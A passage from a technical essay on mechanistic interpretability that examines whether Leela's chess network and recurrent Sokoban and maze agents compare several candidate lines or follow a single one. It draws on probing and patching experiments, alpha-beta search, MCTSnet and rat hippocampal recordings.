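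But a network that verifies one line and has a fallback is already searching over two candidates. Here it chose between the knight move and the queen move by comparing their scores, although the knight's score came from following a line and the queen's came from a heuristic.

Checking a proposed line and searching differ only in degree. One could object that a search has to examine each candidate, and that a glance at the queen move doesn't count. But then the difference is only how far the network followed each candidate, which was three moves for one and none for the queen move. It could also follow the queen move for one move, or for three, and then go on to a third candidate, without becoming a different kind of algorithm. The useful measurements are how many candidates the network scores and how much computation it uses on each.

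There is some evidence that the second-choice move in a Leela network has its own supporting computation. Lin and colleagues listed the 100 most influential features behind each of BT4's top two moves and found that the lists overlapped by only 7% on average. This does not show that the network follows a line for both moves. In the older network, L12H12 sends information about the third move back to the first move's square near the end of the forward pass. This leaves little room to build and check a second line from scratch, which suggests that a fallback would have to be ready in advance.

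### A planner that learns from single imagined lines

Researchers have had to infer verification in Leela from indirect effects, but they can observe it directly in a small recurrent network that Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) built in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*. The network can stop and imagine a route before it moves. They meant it as a model of how the brain's prefrontal cortex and hippocampus might plan together.

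The network moves around a maze on a four-by-four grid. It has 20 seconds to find a hidden goal and then return to it as often as it can from random starting points. At each tick it can either move one step, which takes 400 milliseconds, or perform a rollout, which takes 120. In a rollout, the network samples an action from its policy, predicts the resulting position with a learned model of the maze, and repeats this from the predicted position for up to eight steps or until it reaches the predicted goal. It then receives the imagined actions as input, along with one bit indicating whether the route reached the goal.

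To measure the effect of one line, Jensen and colleagues forced a single rollout just after the network had found the goal and started from a new position. They compared the probability of the first imagined action before and after the rollout. It rose when the imagined route reached the goal and fell when it did not. Because they drew a successful and an unsuccessful rollout from the same maze, position and internal state, the difference in the network's choice must come from the imagined line and its outcome. The network is therefore verifying a line that it can reject, in which case it can move in another direction.

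More rollouts helped further. The team forced the network to perform a set number of rollouts, prevented any more, and counted the steps it then took to reach the goal. It took fewer steps as the number of rollouts rose, up to at least 15. In a control run with the same number of ticks but no feedback from the rollouts, the network improved much less, so extra computing time alone explains only a small part of the gain.

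The adjustment resembles policy gradient, a training method that makes a sampled action more likely when its reward is above a baseline and less likely when it is below. The formula for the fourth step of verification has the same form. In Jensen's network, however, the weights stay fixed after training, and a rollout changes only the internal state from which the network computes its next choice.

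The network's use of rollouts also fits the arithmetic of the 70% example, since a check helps less when the first proposal is usually right. Networks of every size the team trained performed more rollouts early in training and fewer as their immediate choices improved, and smaller networks often performed more than larger ones.

The model is clearly limited as evidence about Leela because its designers built in the rollout procedure. The network learned when to use rollouts and how to respond to them, but it did not have to develop the procedure itself. The model shows that a network can improve its choice from one imagined line at a time, but not whether ordinary training on chess would produce the same procedure inside a single pass.

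Jensen and colleagues expect that each rollout mainly improves the state from which the network draws the next one, rather than adding to a set of remembered routes from which the network chooses, although they did not test this directly. If they are right, a researcher who examined the network after its fifteenth rollout might be able to read out only the latest route, even though the fourteen earlier ones had also shaped the choice.

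## The view that the network explores branches one after another

A conventional chess program may compare millions of lines during a search, but at any moment it holds only the one it is examining. A network could work the same way. Leela might examine a few continuations in turn across its layers, and the Sokoban networks might do so across their ticks.

This procedure is called sequential tree search. It visits branches one at a time and keeps an incumbent, the best candidate so far and its score.

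### Why a search program holds only one line

A depth-first program plays the first move on its list, then the first reply to that move, and continues to a fixed depth, where it scores the position. It then takes back the last move and tries the next one. When it has tried every move at that level, it takes back one more move and tries the next one there, continuing this way until it has tried every first move.

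If every position offers $b$ moves, there are $b^d$ lines of $d$ moves. The program needs to store only the $d$ moves of the current line and, for each level of that line, the untried moves and the best score so far. Chess offers about 35 moves per position on average, so a search six moves deep would cover about 1.8 billion lines, but the program would hold only one six-move line at a time. This works because the program can discard a branch once it has the branch's score. If a first move is worth 0.4, for example, the program can keep that score and discard the lines that established it.

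### A search through fourteen positions

In a small invented tree, White plays A or B, Black replies 1 or 2, and White then plays x or y. This gives 14 positions after the starting one (2 + 4 + 8). The last eight are leaves (positions at the end of a line), and the program scores each from 0 (White loses) to 1 (White wins). "A1x" is the line in which White plays A, Black replies 1 and White plays x. In the last column, a researcher is assumed to have a probe that reads the current line perfectly.

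| Step | Current line | Incumbent after the step | What a probe would read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | One move of a line that loses out |
| 2 | A1 | none | Two moves of a line that loses out |
| 3 | A1x (0.4) | none | A full line that loses out |
| 4 | A1y (0.2) | none | A full line that loses out |
| 5 | A2 | none | Two moves of a line that loses out |
| 6 | A2x (0.5) | none | A full line that loses out |
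| 7 | A2y (0.3) | A, 0.4 | A full line that loses out |
| 8 | B | A, 0.4 | First move of the principal line |
| 9 | B1 | A, 0.4 | First two moves of the principal line |
| 10 | B1x (0.6) | A, 0.4 | The principal line |
| 11 | B1y (0.3) | A, 0.4 | The principal line except its last move |
| 12 | B2 | A, 0.4 | Right first move, wrong reply |
| 13 | B2x (0.8) | A, 0.4 | Right first move, wrong reply |
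| 14 | B2y (0.7) | B, 0.6 | Right first move, wrong reply |

White picks the higher score at each turn and Black the lower. If Black answers A with reply 1, White would continue with x and get 0.4. Reply 2 would give White 0.5, so Black chooses reply 1 and A is worth 0.4. A becomes the incumbent at step 7. By the same reasoning, B is worth 0.6, so it replaces A as the incumbent at the last step.

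The probe never finds more than one line at a time, although the program compares eight. It finds the principal line, B1x, at only one of the fourteen steps. By the end, the current line is B2y, which neither side would choose. To report the principal line when it finishes, the program has to copy that line and store it with the score, as chess programs do.

Jenner and colleagues trained a probe for the third move, which was most accurate after layer 12. If Leela searches sequentially, the probe was probably decoding a stored copy of the best line found so far, because the line being explored at that point would often have been an alternative that the search was about to reject.

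### How pruning shortens the search

Alpha-beta pruning skips branches that cannot change the result. According to *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994), most programs for two-player games use it or a variation on it.

At step 6 of the example, the program finds that reply 2 lets White reach 0.5. Reply 1 limits White to 0.4, so Black will not choose reply 2, whatever y is worth, and the program can skip step 7. It can also skip step 14, because reply 2 there lets White reach 0.8 and reply 1 limits White to 0.6. It scores six of the eight leaves and reaches the same answer.

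The search does better if it starts with B, because it then needs only five leaves. The first three give B a value of 0.6. The search then tries A with reply 1 and gets 0.4. Black can therefore hold White below 0.6 after A, so the search drops A without trying reply 2.

Five is also the minimum. For a tree with $b$ moves at every position and a depth of $d$, the smallest number of leaves that a program has to score is

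$$b^{\lceil d/2 \rceil} + b^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding $d/2$ up and down. The formula counts the leaves in two proofs. The first establishes that White can get at least 0.6, which takes one good White move at each turn against every Black reply: B1x and B2x. The second establishes that White cannot get more, which takes one good Black reply against every White move: B1x, B1y, A1x and A1y. The two proofs share the leaf at the end of the principal line, so the total is 4 + 2 − 1 = 5. Plaat and colleagues credit the formula to Knuth and Moore, whose analysis appeared in 1975, while the Chessprogramming wiki traces it to a theorem that Michael Levin stated in 1961.

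With three legal moves at every position, an alpha-beta search three moves deep must evaluate at least 11 of the 27 leaves. With thirty legal moves, it must evaluate at least 929 of 27,000. It reaches these minimums only if it tries the best move first every time, and it prunes nothing if it always tries the worst first.

Real programs come close to the ideal order. Plaat and colleagues measured how often, in strong chess, checkers and Othello programs, the first move tried was the one that let the program skip the rest. This happened over 90% of the time in deeply searched positions. Near the leaves, it happened roughly 90% of the time for chess and checkers and 75% for Othello. A network whose early layers already rank the moves could order its branches the same way.

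Pruning also gives sequential search an advantage over parallel search. A program can skip A's second reply only because it has already finished searching B. If it scored all eight leaves at once, it would have no earlier result to prune with.

### Fitting the search into the layers

A network can take at most as many sequential steps as it has layers. Suppose one layer can visit one position, which means playing a move on an imagined board and, at the end of a line, scoring the result. The table gives the number of positions in several trees, each three moves deep.

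| Choices at each turn | Positions in the full tree | Positions with perfect pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Two for White, one for Black | 8 | 8 |
| Two for each side | 14 | 10 |
| Three for each side | 39 | 19 |
| Thirty for each side | 27,930 | 1,018 |

The 14-position tree barely fits into Leela's 15 layers, and the 39-position tree does not fit even with perfect pruning.

The Sokoban network has less depth for each action. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a version with three layers that run for three ticks before every action, which gives nine sequential layer applications. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) made a similar agent stand still for five steps before it acted. This added 15 ticks, or 45 layer applications, enough for the 39-position tree. But Sokoban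 has four possible moves at each turn and no opponent, so a full tree three moves deep has 84 positions. Solutions usually run much longer than three moves, so a sequential search would have to be very selective.

Assuming one position per layer is probably generous to Leela, because the first layers have to process the board and any search that feeds the attention head L12H12 must finish by layer 12. If a single layer could handle a whole line, the three-choice tree would need 11 steps at best, which fits, but the chess experiments give no evidence that one layer can do this much.

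The first row of the table matters most for the existing evidence because, in the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues kept, Black's reply along the winning line is close to forced. If the same is true after White's other candidate move, a search over two candidates needs only eight positions. Plaat and colleagues similarly note that, in chess programs, a series of checks leads to a small tree because there are usually few ways out of check. Leela's depth therefore excludes a broad sequential search, but not a short one in the kind of position where researchers have looked for search.

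### Width and depth

Even where a sequential search fits, training may have done little to favor it. Leela is far wider than it is deep. Each layer passes on 768 numbers for each of 64 squares, or 49,152 in all. Leela's input describes the pieces on a board with 768 numbers, as twelve maps of 64 squares. By this crude measure, the activations between two layers could hold 64 boards.

A network with this much capacity could examine the branches in parallel. It could process all the first moves in one layer, all the replies in the next and all the third moves in the one after, then use three more layers to pass the best scores back to the first moves. Those six layers would be enough for 14 positions or for 39, while a sequential search would need more layers for each added branch. Since Leela performs the same arithmetic on every position whether or not a branch is worth examining, pruning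 would help only if later layers used the steps it freed.

Leela also has separate weights in each layer, so to search sequentially it would have to learn the operation "go to the next branch" separately in every layer that performs it. This is possible, because Leela has learned piece-movement heads in layers throughout the network, but those heads would serve a parallel search equally well.

Lines searched in parallel can interfere with each other. If one line puts a rook on h4 and another puts a knight there, the network has to keep the two apart in the activations for that square. Examining the lines at different layers would avoid the clash. With only a handful of lines, though, 768 numbers per square should leave enough space for both. The objection from width seems to me the stronger consideration for Leela, and it suggests that any comparison of lines there would be at least partly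 parallel. The network could also work on a few lines together and then move on to a few more.

### Networks that repeat their layers

The objection is much weaker for recurrent networks, because they use the same weights at every tick. Once such a network has learned how to move on to the next branch, it can do so as often as its ticks allow. Extra depth takes more time but no extra weights. The Sokoban network also carries its memory from one action to the next, so it could in principle continue a search while moving. A language model gets extra depth in a similar way when it writes out one attempt at a problem, abandons it and starts another.

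Recurrence makes a sequential search feasible, but a network may use its ticks for something else. Bush and colleagues report that their Sokoban agent seems to extend several plans at the same time, and they compare its procedure to "parallelized bidirectional search". Each tick in that agent lengthens many path fragments at once, so the network can extend its plans without having to take turns between alternatives.

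### What a sequential search leaves behind

A network that examines lines one after another must store more than the current line. Without the best line so far and its score, it could not determine at step 14 whether B's 0.6 is an improvement. It also needs some record of which branches it has tried, or it might examine the same one again.

Researchers could test for an incumbent by changing its stored score. In the example, A's score of 0.4 has no effect until step 14, when the program compares it with B's. If an experimenter raised the score to 0.7 at step 10, the program would finish its search of B normally and then play A. The same change after step 14 would have no effect. A network that follows one line without checking it has no such score to change. A network that checks one line against a fallback does have a score for the fallback, but that score comes from a heuristic. To rule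 out this kind of network, the experimenter would also have to show that the score came from working out a line.

The incumbent could be difficult to find in Leela, because the network computes a score for every legal move anyway. The incumbent's score might just be the current score on its target square. In that case, a researcher who found two high scores in a middle layer could not tell from the scores alone whether either came from a search.

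Efficient programs store much more than the minimum. Different orders of the same moves often lead to the same position, so programs keep a transposition table of results for positions they have already searched. In the chess program that Plaat and colleagues tested, recognising repeated positions cut the smallest possible tree for a nine-move search by a factor of four. Their programs also searched to increasing depths, using the table to start each search with the best move from the last one. A learned search with similar aids would leave traces of many positions, so finding only one line would be harder to explain. A single line fits best with a plain depth-first search that stores almost nothing.

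### A network built to search one path at a time

MCTSnet is a neural network designed to search one path at a time. In *Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018) started from Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods that includes Leela's search program, and replaced its hand-written rules with trained components. They tested the network on Sokoban.

The network keeps a memory vector for every position it has visited, and each simulation has three stages.

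1. Starting from the current position, a learned policy picks one move after another, using the memory at each position, until it reaches a position that the search has not visited before.
2. An embedding network evaluates the new position and writes its first memory vector.
3. A backup network goes back along the path and updates the memory of each position from the memory of the one after it.

Memories off the path do not change. After the last simulation, a readout network chooses a move from the memory at the starting position alone. That vector must therefore contain whatever the earlier simulations contributed to the decision. It serves as the incumbent, although it need not consist of a single move and a single number.

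A sequential search has to protect its stored result as it explores new branches. Guez and colleagues gave the backup network a learned gate, a factor between 0 and 1 that controls how much of each new result enters the memory, so the network can ignore what comes back from an unhelpful branch. A simpler backup network without the gate became numerically unstable when the number of simulations was large, since every simulation rewrote the same vectors.

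Because all of MCTSnet's simulations share the same weights, the team could train versions with different numbers of simulations, and those with more generally reached better results in fewer training steps. MCTSnet also beat a standard Monte Carlo tree search that used more than ten times as much computation. It still performed reasonably with a random policy for choosing paths, so part of its skill came from how it combined results.

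Like the maze network of Jensen and colleagues, however, the network did not have to discover the procedure, because its designers supplied the tree-shaped memory, the loop over simulations and an exact simulator of the game. Guez and colleagues doubted that an earlier learned planner could branch in complex ways, because its memory had no such structure. Leela and the Sokoban networks have no tree-shaped memory either. This is a serious obstacle to a search that keeps statistics on every position, but less of an obstacle to a depth-first search, which only has to store the current line and the best result so far.

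MCTSnet's internals would also look different from Leela's. After 25 simulations, MCTSnet holds memories for up to 25 positions, and a researcher who could read all of them could reconstruct the search tree.

### Rats that alternate between two futures

The rat hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, represents possible futures one after another. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus*, recorded from this region in twelve rats. The rats ran along a central corridor that split into a left and a right arm, and they had to choose the correct arm without any external cue.

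Many neurons in the hippocampus are place cells, which fire for particular locations. As a rat approached the junction, cells for the two arms could fire in strict alternation, left in one cycle of roughly 125 milliseconds and right in the next. The cycles matched the theta rhythm, a regular oscillation in the hippocampus of moving rats. Activity in the first half of a cycle tended to represent the rat's actual location, and the arms ahead appeared mainly in the second half.

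To check that the alternation was real, the team decoded the represented location from all the recorded cells together and found 141 stretches in which it switched between the arms over at least four successive cycles. They compared these with shuffled cycle orders, and 93 were unlikely to have arisen by chance. Alternation was also more common across the whole dataset than in shuffled versions (P = 0.0034). It occurred while the rats were running, without visible hesitation. Individual cells were more likely to skip every other cycle when the rat was approaching the choice than when it was returning.

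The hippocampus here meets one requirement of a sequential search by representing several candidates one at a time. *Skipping ahead* (Robinson and Brandon, 2021) describes the same separation of future paths across alternating cycles in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in decisions. The evidence does not show the rest of a search. Kay and colleagues did not find a score for either arm or a stored best option, and the arm they decoded did not reliably predict which way the rat would go. The alternation could supply candidates for another brain region to compare, or it could serve a different purpose.

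The study is more useful as a warning about measurement. In any one cycle, an observer would see a single future path and might conclude that the rat had only one in mind. Averaging over many cycles also hides the alternation, because it mixes the left and right arms, and Kay and colleagues caution that analyses over long timescales can miss such patterns. Probes on Leela have a similar problem. Each probe reads a single layer and is trained on thousands of puzzles, so if the network considered its candidate lines in a different order in each puzzle, the probe would have no consistent signal from the rejected lines to learn.

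## Whether other lines are present that the experiments could not see

The chess experiments would probably have found only one line even if Leela considered several in every puzzle, because each step of the method, from the choice of puzzles to the form of the probe, focused on the principal line.

### A method built around one line

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves, with one winning move and a nearly forced reply, so every position had one good line, which Leela also played. The network may have evaluated bad lines in these positions and discarded them, but the method could not detect that.

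The probe learned to predict the third move of the same line, which Lichess had recorded for each puzzle. If Leela also represented a rook check that it later rejected, training penalized the probe for naming that check, so the probe learned to ignore rejected lines.

The probe also depended on the first move, because Jenner and colleagues gave it the target square of the move Leela had chosen. They trained and tested it only on first moves of the principal line, so finding out whether Leela has also worked out a follow-up to a quiet queen move would require giving the probe the queen's target square.

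Jenner described the underlying difficulty in the LessWrong post about the work. The team's first idea was to probe for future board positions, but a position can have several plausible futures. The network might represent only the most likely one, all of them with their probabilities, or a separate future for each first move. A researcher has to guess which of these the network represents before training the probe.

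Patching has a similar but less obvious bias. The team measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell. If Leela had compared a second line with the first, damaging the second would have removed a competitor, and the log odds would have risen or stayed the same. For the comparison with the other 61 squares, the team used the largest fall in each puzzle, which would have missed a square where patching had that effect.

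### What finding one line does to the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much such a finding should change anyone's mind. Let $S$ be the reading on which the network searches, $F$ the reading on which it follows a line without checking it, and $L$ the finding of a single line. Then

$$\frac{P(S \mid L)}{P(F \mid L)} = \frac{P(L \mid S)}{P(L \mid F)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(F)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If the method returns one line equally often under both readings, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

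The table illustrates this with invented starting probabilities. The "one-line method" gives a single line 95% of the time, whichever reading is true. The "open method" gives a second line 60% of the time if the network searches, and a false second line 5% of the time if it does not.

| | Follows without checking | Checks one line | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any experiment | 50% | 30% | 20% |
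| One-line method finds one line | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Open method finds one line | 57% | 34% | 10% |
| Open method finds two lines | 16% | 9% | 75% |

Either result from the open method is informative. With the one-line method, the expected result has a likelihood ratio of 1 on every puzzle, so even 22,500 puzzles leave the probabilities unchanged.

The ratio for the real probe is probably a little below 1, because a search could store only the best first move and its score and discard the rest of the line, and the probe would then have had trouble reading the third move. If that possibility lowered the chance of the finding under search from 95% to 80%, the probability of search in the example would fall from 20% to 17%. This argument covers only the number of lines. The experiment in which Jenner and colleagues blocked the consequences of the third move bears on whether the network follows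 a line or checks it.

Readers of these results therefore largely keep their earlier expectations, which differ. Jenner wrote that he strongly suspected Leela sometimes compares several lines, based on anecdotal evidence that was hard to turn into systematic experiments. A commenter under the post argued that networks tend to have far more computing power than they need, so a network that can look ahead along one line should be able to do so along several in parallel. But the commenter also noted that strength in a comparable chess network seems to stop improving after about eight layers, which might mean that networks of this type have difficulty learning deeper look-ahead.

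### A readable line that the network does not play

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on 8,648 puzzles that an intermediate layer of Leela solves but the final output gets wrong. The third move's target square again had an outsized effect, and a probe could still read the third move of the winning line. The interventions had somewhat smaller effects because Leela gives the correct move a lower probability in these puzzles, which leaves less probability to remove.

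A probe can read a line that Leela does not play. In 68.3% of these puzzles, Leela replaced the winning move with a quiet one. The tests did not check whether Leela also represented a continuation of the quiet move. If it did, its activations held two lines in the same pass, and a probe for the winning line would have detected only that one.

The result covers only first moves that ranked highest at some layer. The team also required Leela to find the rest of the line after the first move was played. A search would reject many moves that never rank highest at any layer, and this experiment gives no information about them.

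### Positions with two branches

Cruz made the most direct attempt to find a second line. For this, the experimenter has to know both lines in advance, and Cruz used Leela's own probabilities to define them. A puzzle had to meet several conditions, of which these matter most:

- Leela gives at least 30% to each of two first moves, one of which is the winning move.
- After either first move, Leela gives at least 70% to one reply, and then at least 70% to one follow-up.
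- The winning line is three moves long and does not end in mate, because Leela seems to process mates differently.
- The first and third moves of the two lines land on four different squares.

Of 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles, 609 passed, or about one in 6,700. The condition on the four squares also removes pairs of lines in which the player makes the same two moves in the opposite order, which would hardly count as alternatives.

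For each puzzle, Cruz altered the board so that the first moves of the two lines, A and B, stayed legal but became much less attractive, and then patched one square at a time. Patching the target square of B's first move consistently raised the odds of A's first move. Patching the target square of B's third move often did so too, and the same held with A and B exchanged. The appendix gives curves for four groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, 267 in all, less than half of the set. The effects were smaller than in the one-line experiments and clearest in the groups where the attention head L12H12 is most active.

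Part of this result is arithmetic, because lowering B's score raises the probability of every other move. If A and B each have 45% and the other moves share 10%, lowering B's score by 1 takes A from 45% to 63%, a rise of 0.73 in log odds, with A's score unchanged. The rise shows that B's third move supports B's first move, which the one-line experiments could not detect, but it does not show that Leela compared the two lines.

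Cruz also cut individual links in L12H12. The head carried information from A's third move to A's first move, and from B's third move to B's first move, but no significant information between the lines. One would expect this pattern from a network that keeps two lines separate.

This separation did not hold in positions with two mates. No Lichess puzzle offered two different first moves that both sacrifice a piece and mate on the third move, so Cruz composed such positions by hand. In these positions, the head also linked the third move of each line to the first move of the other. Cruz suggests that Leela may be evaluating several winning lines in a sophisticated way. But the crossed links could equally mean that the head mixes the lines up. Leela missed both mates in one of these positions, which are so rare that its training may not have included any.

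### What an even split selects for

Cruz needed positions where Leela is undecided, because an alternative that gets 2% of the probability leaves too little to measure. But using them limits the conclusions in three ways.

One problem is that the curves are averages over puzzles. Suppose Leela follows only one line per position, A in five of ten puzzles and B in the other five. Patching A's third move might then lower the log odds of A's first move by 0.6 in the first five puzzles and have no effect in the others, and the reverse would hold for B. Both effects would average 0.3. A network that represents both lines in all ten puzzles, with an effect of 0.3 each, would give the same averages.

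An even split makes this more likely, because a network whose heuristics favour A but whose single line of look-ahead begins with B could easily end up undecided between the two. A sample of undecided positions may therefore contain unusually many in which heuristics and look-ahead favour different moves. Cruz also reports that the two first moves have noticeably different probabilities in about half to two thirds of the puzzles, so the puzzles within a group are not all alike.

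The remaining problem favours the search reading. Each of these puzzles has only one winning move, but Leela gives a similar probability to a move that does not win. If it compared the two lines, the comparison failed to separate them. When a search works, the rejected move gets a low probability, and the 30% threshold removes the puzzle. Cruz's sample therefore leaves out most of the positions in which a working search would have rejected a line, so it cannot be used to estimate how often Leela considers two lines in ordinary play.

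Even with these reservations, the experiment makes one version of the first reading less likely. A pure greedy rollout computes a continuation for only one first move, so it would be surprising if the follow-up to a different first move also mattered. The two versions in which the third move influences the first remain possible, but Leela would have to feed back follow-ups for several first moves at once, or have learned a separate pattern for each. Cruz likewise concludes that the results cannot definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

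### Whether Leela processes the branches at the same time

Cruz goes further and concludes that the network considers several lines at once, citing attention heads that specialise in mating or non-mating lines. These heads show that Leela treats different kinds of position differently, but not that it considers more than one line in the same position.

The layer-by-layer curves do not establish the timing either. Information written to a square stays there until a later layer uses or overwrites it. Suppose Leela computed A's third move in layer 5 and B's in layer 8, and L12H12 read both in layer 12. Patching A's square would matter from layer 5 to layer 11, and patching B's from layer 8 to layer 11. The two curves would overlap for four layers, even though the network had computed the lines one after the other.

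The points where the curves start to rise are more informative, but averaging blurs them unless the network considers the lines in the same order in every puzzle. The appendix labels the likelier line A, so if the network always began with the likelier move, A's curve would rise first. The start of each curve also depends on the altered board, because patching a square has no effect until the difference between the boards has reached it, and that may take longer for one line's square than for the other's.

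L12H12 gives better evidence that Leela holds two lines at the same time. The head computes all its attention weights in a single step, so if it moves information about both third moves back in the same puzzle, that information must already be on their squares when layer 12 begins. It could still have arrived in different layers, and a sequential search that keeps its best line while it finishes another would look the same at that point. Cruz reports averages here too, so a researcher would first have to check that both links matter in the same puzzle, which only requires counting such puzzles among the existing positions.

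### Two ways to give mate

Jenner described a different kind of test when Filan asked what happens if a position offers two routes to mate. The team had set up a few puzzles with two possible first moves, each of which starts a mating sequence. When they intervened on one move, Leela's evaluation stayed high. When they intervened on both, it dropped by more than the sum of the two separate effects, as if Leela no longer detected a mate. Jenner saw "some kind of logical 'or' or maximum structure" in this.

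A player who can choose a move naturally values a position by the maximum over the available moves. If two moves both win, the position is winning, and it is still winning if one of them is removed. The table compares taking the maximum with other ways a network could combine two mating lines. All figures are invented win probabilities, and in each row the network gives 27% with both lines disabled.

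| How the network combines the lines | Both intact | A disabled | B disabled | Both disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the better of the two | 95% | 95% | 95% | 27% |
| Follows only line A | 95% | 27% | 95% | 27% |
| Adds a moderate bonus for each | 95% | 73% | 73% | 27% |
| Adds a large bonus for each | 99.9% | 95% | 95% | 27% |

Jenner's description matches the top row and rules out the two middle ones. It does not clearly rule out the bottom row, in which the network never compares the lines. Either threat alone brings the evaluation close to certainty, so losing the other barely changes the percentage. The difference is clear in log odds, where disabling one line changes nothing in the top row but lowers the log odds by 4 in the bottom row, and disabling both lines in the bottom row lowers them by 8. Jenner did not tell Filan which scale the team used.

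One of Cruz's observations fits adding slightly better than taking the maximum. Cruz found ten puzzles in which the same first move allows two different mating third moves, and examined the one where the attention head L12H12 was most active. Both third moves reinforced the first move, whereas under a strict maximum a second mate would add nothing. This evidence comes from one position and one head, and the head contributed relatively little there.

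In Jenner's puzzles, the two lines also ended similarly. Leela could have represented a single mating threat with two ways to prepare it. It would then have chosen the better of two first moves without following two separate lines to their ends.

The team tried the check once and left it out of the paper, including the appendices. Jenner said they had no rigorous way to run it across many puzzles, because finding suitable ones automatically is not trivial. Part of the difficulty is that Lichess requires its puzzles to have only one move that keeps the advantage, which excludes positions with two winning moves. Filan wondered whether a Lichess tag might mark suitable puzzles, but Jenner thought the tags mostly describe geometric motifs.

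### An experiment that would settle it

A researcher could find suitable positions by running a strong chess engine over ordinary games and keeping the positions with two winning first moves. The two lines should end in clearly different ways, for instance with mates on opposite sides of the board, so that one threat cannot serve both. Jenner and colleagues have published a way to disable a line by blocking what the moving piece would do from its third-move square.

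Each position then needs four runs: one with both lines intact, one with A disabled, one with B disabled and one with both disabled. Let $d_A$, $d_B$ and $d_{AB}$ be the falls in the log odds of winning in the last three, compared with the first. The quantity of interest is

$$I = d_{AB} - (d_A + d_B)$$

If the network takes the better line, $d_A$ and $d_B$ are near zero and $I$ is large. If it adds the two threats, $I$ is zero and both $d_A$ and $d_B$ are substantial. If it follows only one line, $I$ is also zero, but one of $d_A$ and $d_B$ is as large as $d_{AB}$ and the other is near zero. The researcher would have to calculate $I$ for each position before averaging, or the mixture that affects Cruz's curves would affect $I$ too.

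The opponent's choices allow a similar test. When Black has two defences that both refute an attack, a search evaluates the position using the one that is worse for White. If Leela searches this way, disabling one defence should leave White's evaluation low, and disabling both should raise it. If Leela takes the better result at White's turn and the worse one at Black's, it is combining lines as a tree search does. Separate patterns for each attack would not obviously produce this behaviour.

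Two winning lines are still an unusual case, because a search mostly rejects bad lines. To look for rejected lines, a researcher could give the probe the target square of a tempting move that Leela rejects and train it to predict the follow-up that Leela plays after that move. Some of the probe's accuracy would come from the board alone, so it would need to be compared with its accuracy on moves that Leela never rated highly, and on a weaker network. If the probe predicts follow-ups to the tempting moves much more accurately than in those comparisons, the researcher could then change the network's representation of the end of the rejected line so that the line appears to win. The network should switch to that line if it compares lines, and keep playing the same move if it stored the follow-up but never used it.

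## Whether the represented line changes from layer to layer or tick to tick

The three readings also make different predictions about how the represented line changes. A greedy rollout only adds moves to the end. A network that checks a proposed line should hold it steady, then keep or drop it. A sequential search should replace one line with another and may return to an earlier one. Researchers can look for these patterns across Leela's layers and the ticks of the Sokoban networks.

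### Leela's preferred move after each layer

Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens to read a move from each layer of Leela. They set the output of every later layer to zero but kept the rescaling steps in those layers, so that the output head would receive activations in roughly their usual form. This gives a separate policy for the input and for each of the 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and these policies can play chess against each other.

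In the team's tournament, each pair of policies played 400 games from 200 openings, and each policy always chose its most likely move. The results are on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%.

| Policy read after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

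Strength rises quickly up to layer 5 and then gains only 124 points over the next six layers. The last three layers add 1,151 points, more than two thirds of the total gain since layer 0.

This timing partly matches the look-ahead results, since the sharp rise begins in layer 12, where the attention head L12H12 links the third move to the first. But the largest single gain, 598 points, comes later, in the final layer. The tournament games were also ordinary ones, in which look-ahead seems to matter less than in puzzles. Most of the late gain probably has causes other than look-ahead.

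The team also compared each layer's ranking of the moves with the final ranking, using 10,000 positions from games between chess engines. Their measure was Kendall's tau,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of moves that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. The correlation is slightly negative in the early layers, stays low until about layer 12 and then rises sharply. Counting only moves that reached the top five at some layer gave nearly the same result.

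Meanwhile the entropy of the policy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over moves, stays roughly constant across Leela's layers. The layers therefore reorder the moves without making the distribution much more concentrated. This fits poorly with a pure greedy rollout, which would settle the first move at the start and then extend the line.

The lens may exaggerate the disorder, though. A middle layer could store its preferences in a form that the output head can't decode until later layers convert it, and the lens would then produce a ranking that doesn't match those preferences. Other researchers correct for this by training a small translator for each layer. Sandmann and colleagues chose not to, because such translators learn to reproduce the final output and would hide the disagreements they wanted to study.

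### One puzzle through the layers

In the mate in two described earlier, Leela's preference shifts from captures to checks to a knight sacrifice. Black checks with the knight on g3, White's h-pawn has to take it, and a rook mates on h6. The full probabilities move back and forth more than this sequence does.

| Read after | Knight sacrifice on g3 | Queen check on g1 | Rook to h6 | Preferred move |
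|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 15% | 1% | 0% | A capture on e5 (24%) |
| Layer 6 | 27% | 23% | 3% | Sacrifice |
| Layer 7 | 27% | 19% | 9% | Sacrifice |
| Layer 8 | 20% | 15% | 16% | Sacrifice |
| Layer 9 | 19% | 49% | 9% | Queen check |
| Layer 10 | 25% | 47% | 10% | Queen check |
| Layer 11 | 39% | 22% | 28% | Sacrifice |
| Layer 12 | 28% | 3% | 52% | Rook to h6 |
| Layer 13 | 49% | 2% | 10% | Sacrifice |
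| Full network | 88% | 0% | 0% | Sacrifice |

The top-ranked move changes from the sacrifice to a queen check that simply loses the queen, back to the sacrifice, then to a quiet rook move, and back to the sacrifice again.

Other puzzles look different. In one that Leela solves with a knight fork, a capture on a5 leads from layer 4 to layer 13. The fork never gets more than 3% between layers 3 and 12, then jumps to 24% and finally 65%. In another puzzle, the right move already leads after the first layer and loses the lead only briefly.

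### Branches or heuristics

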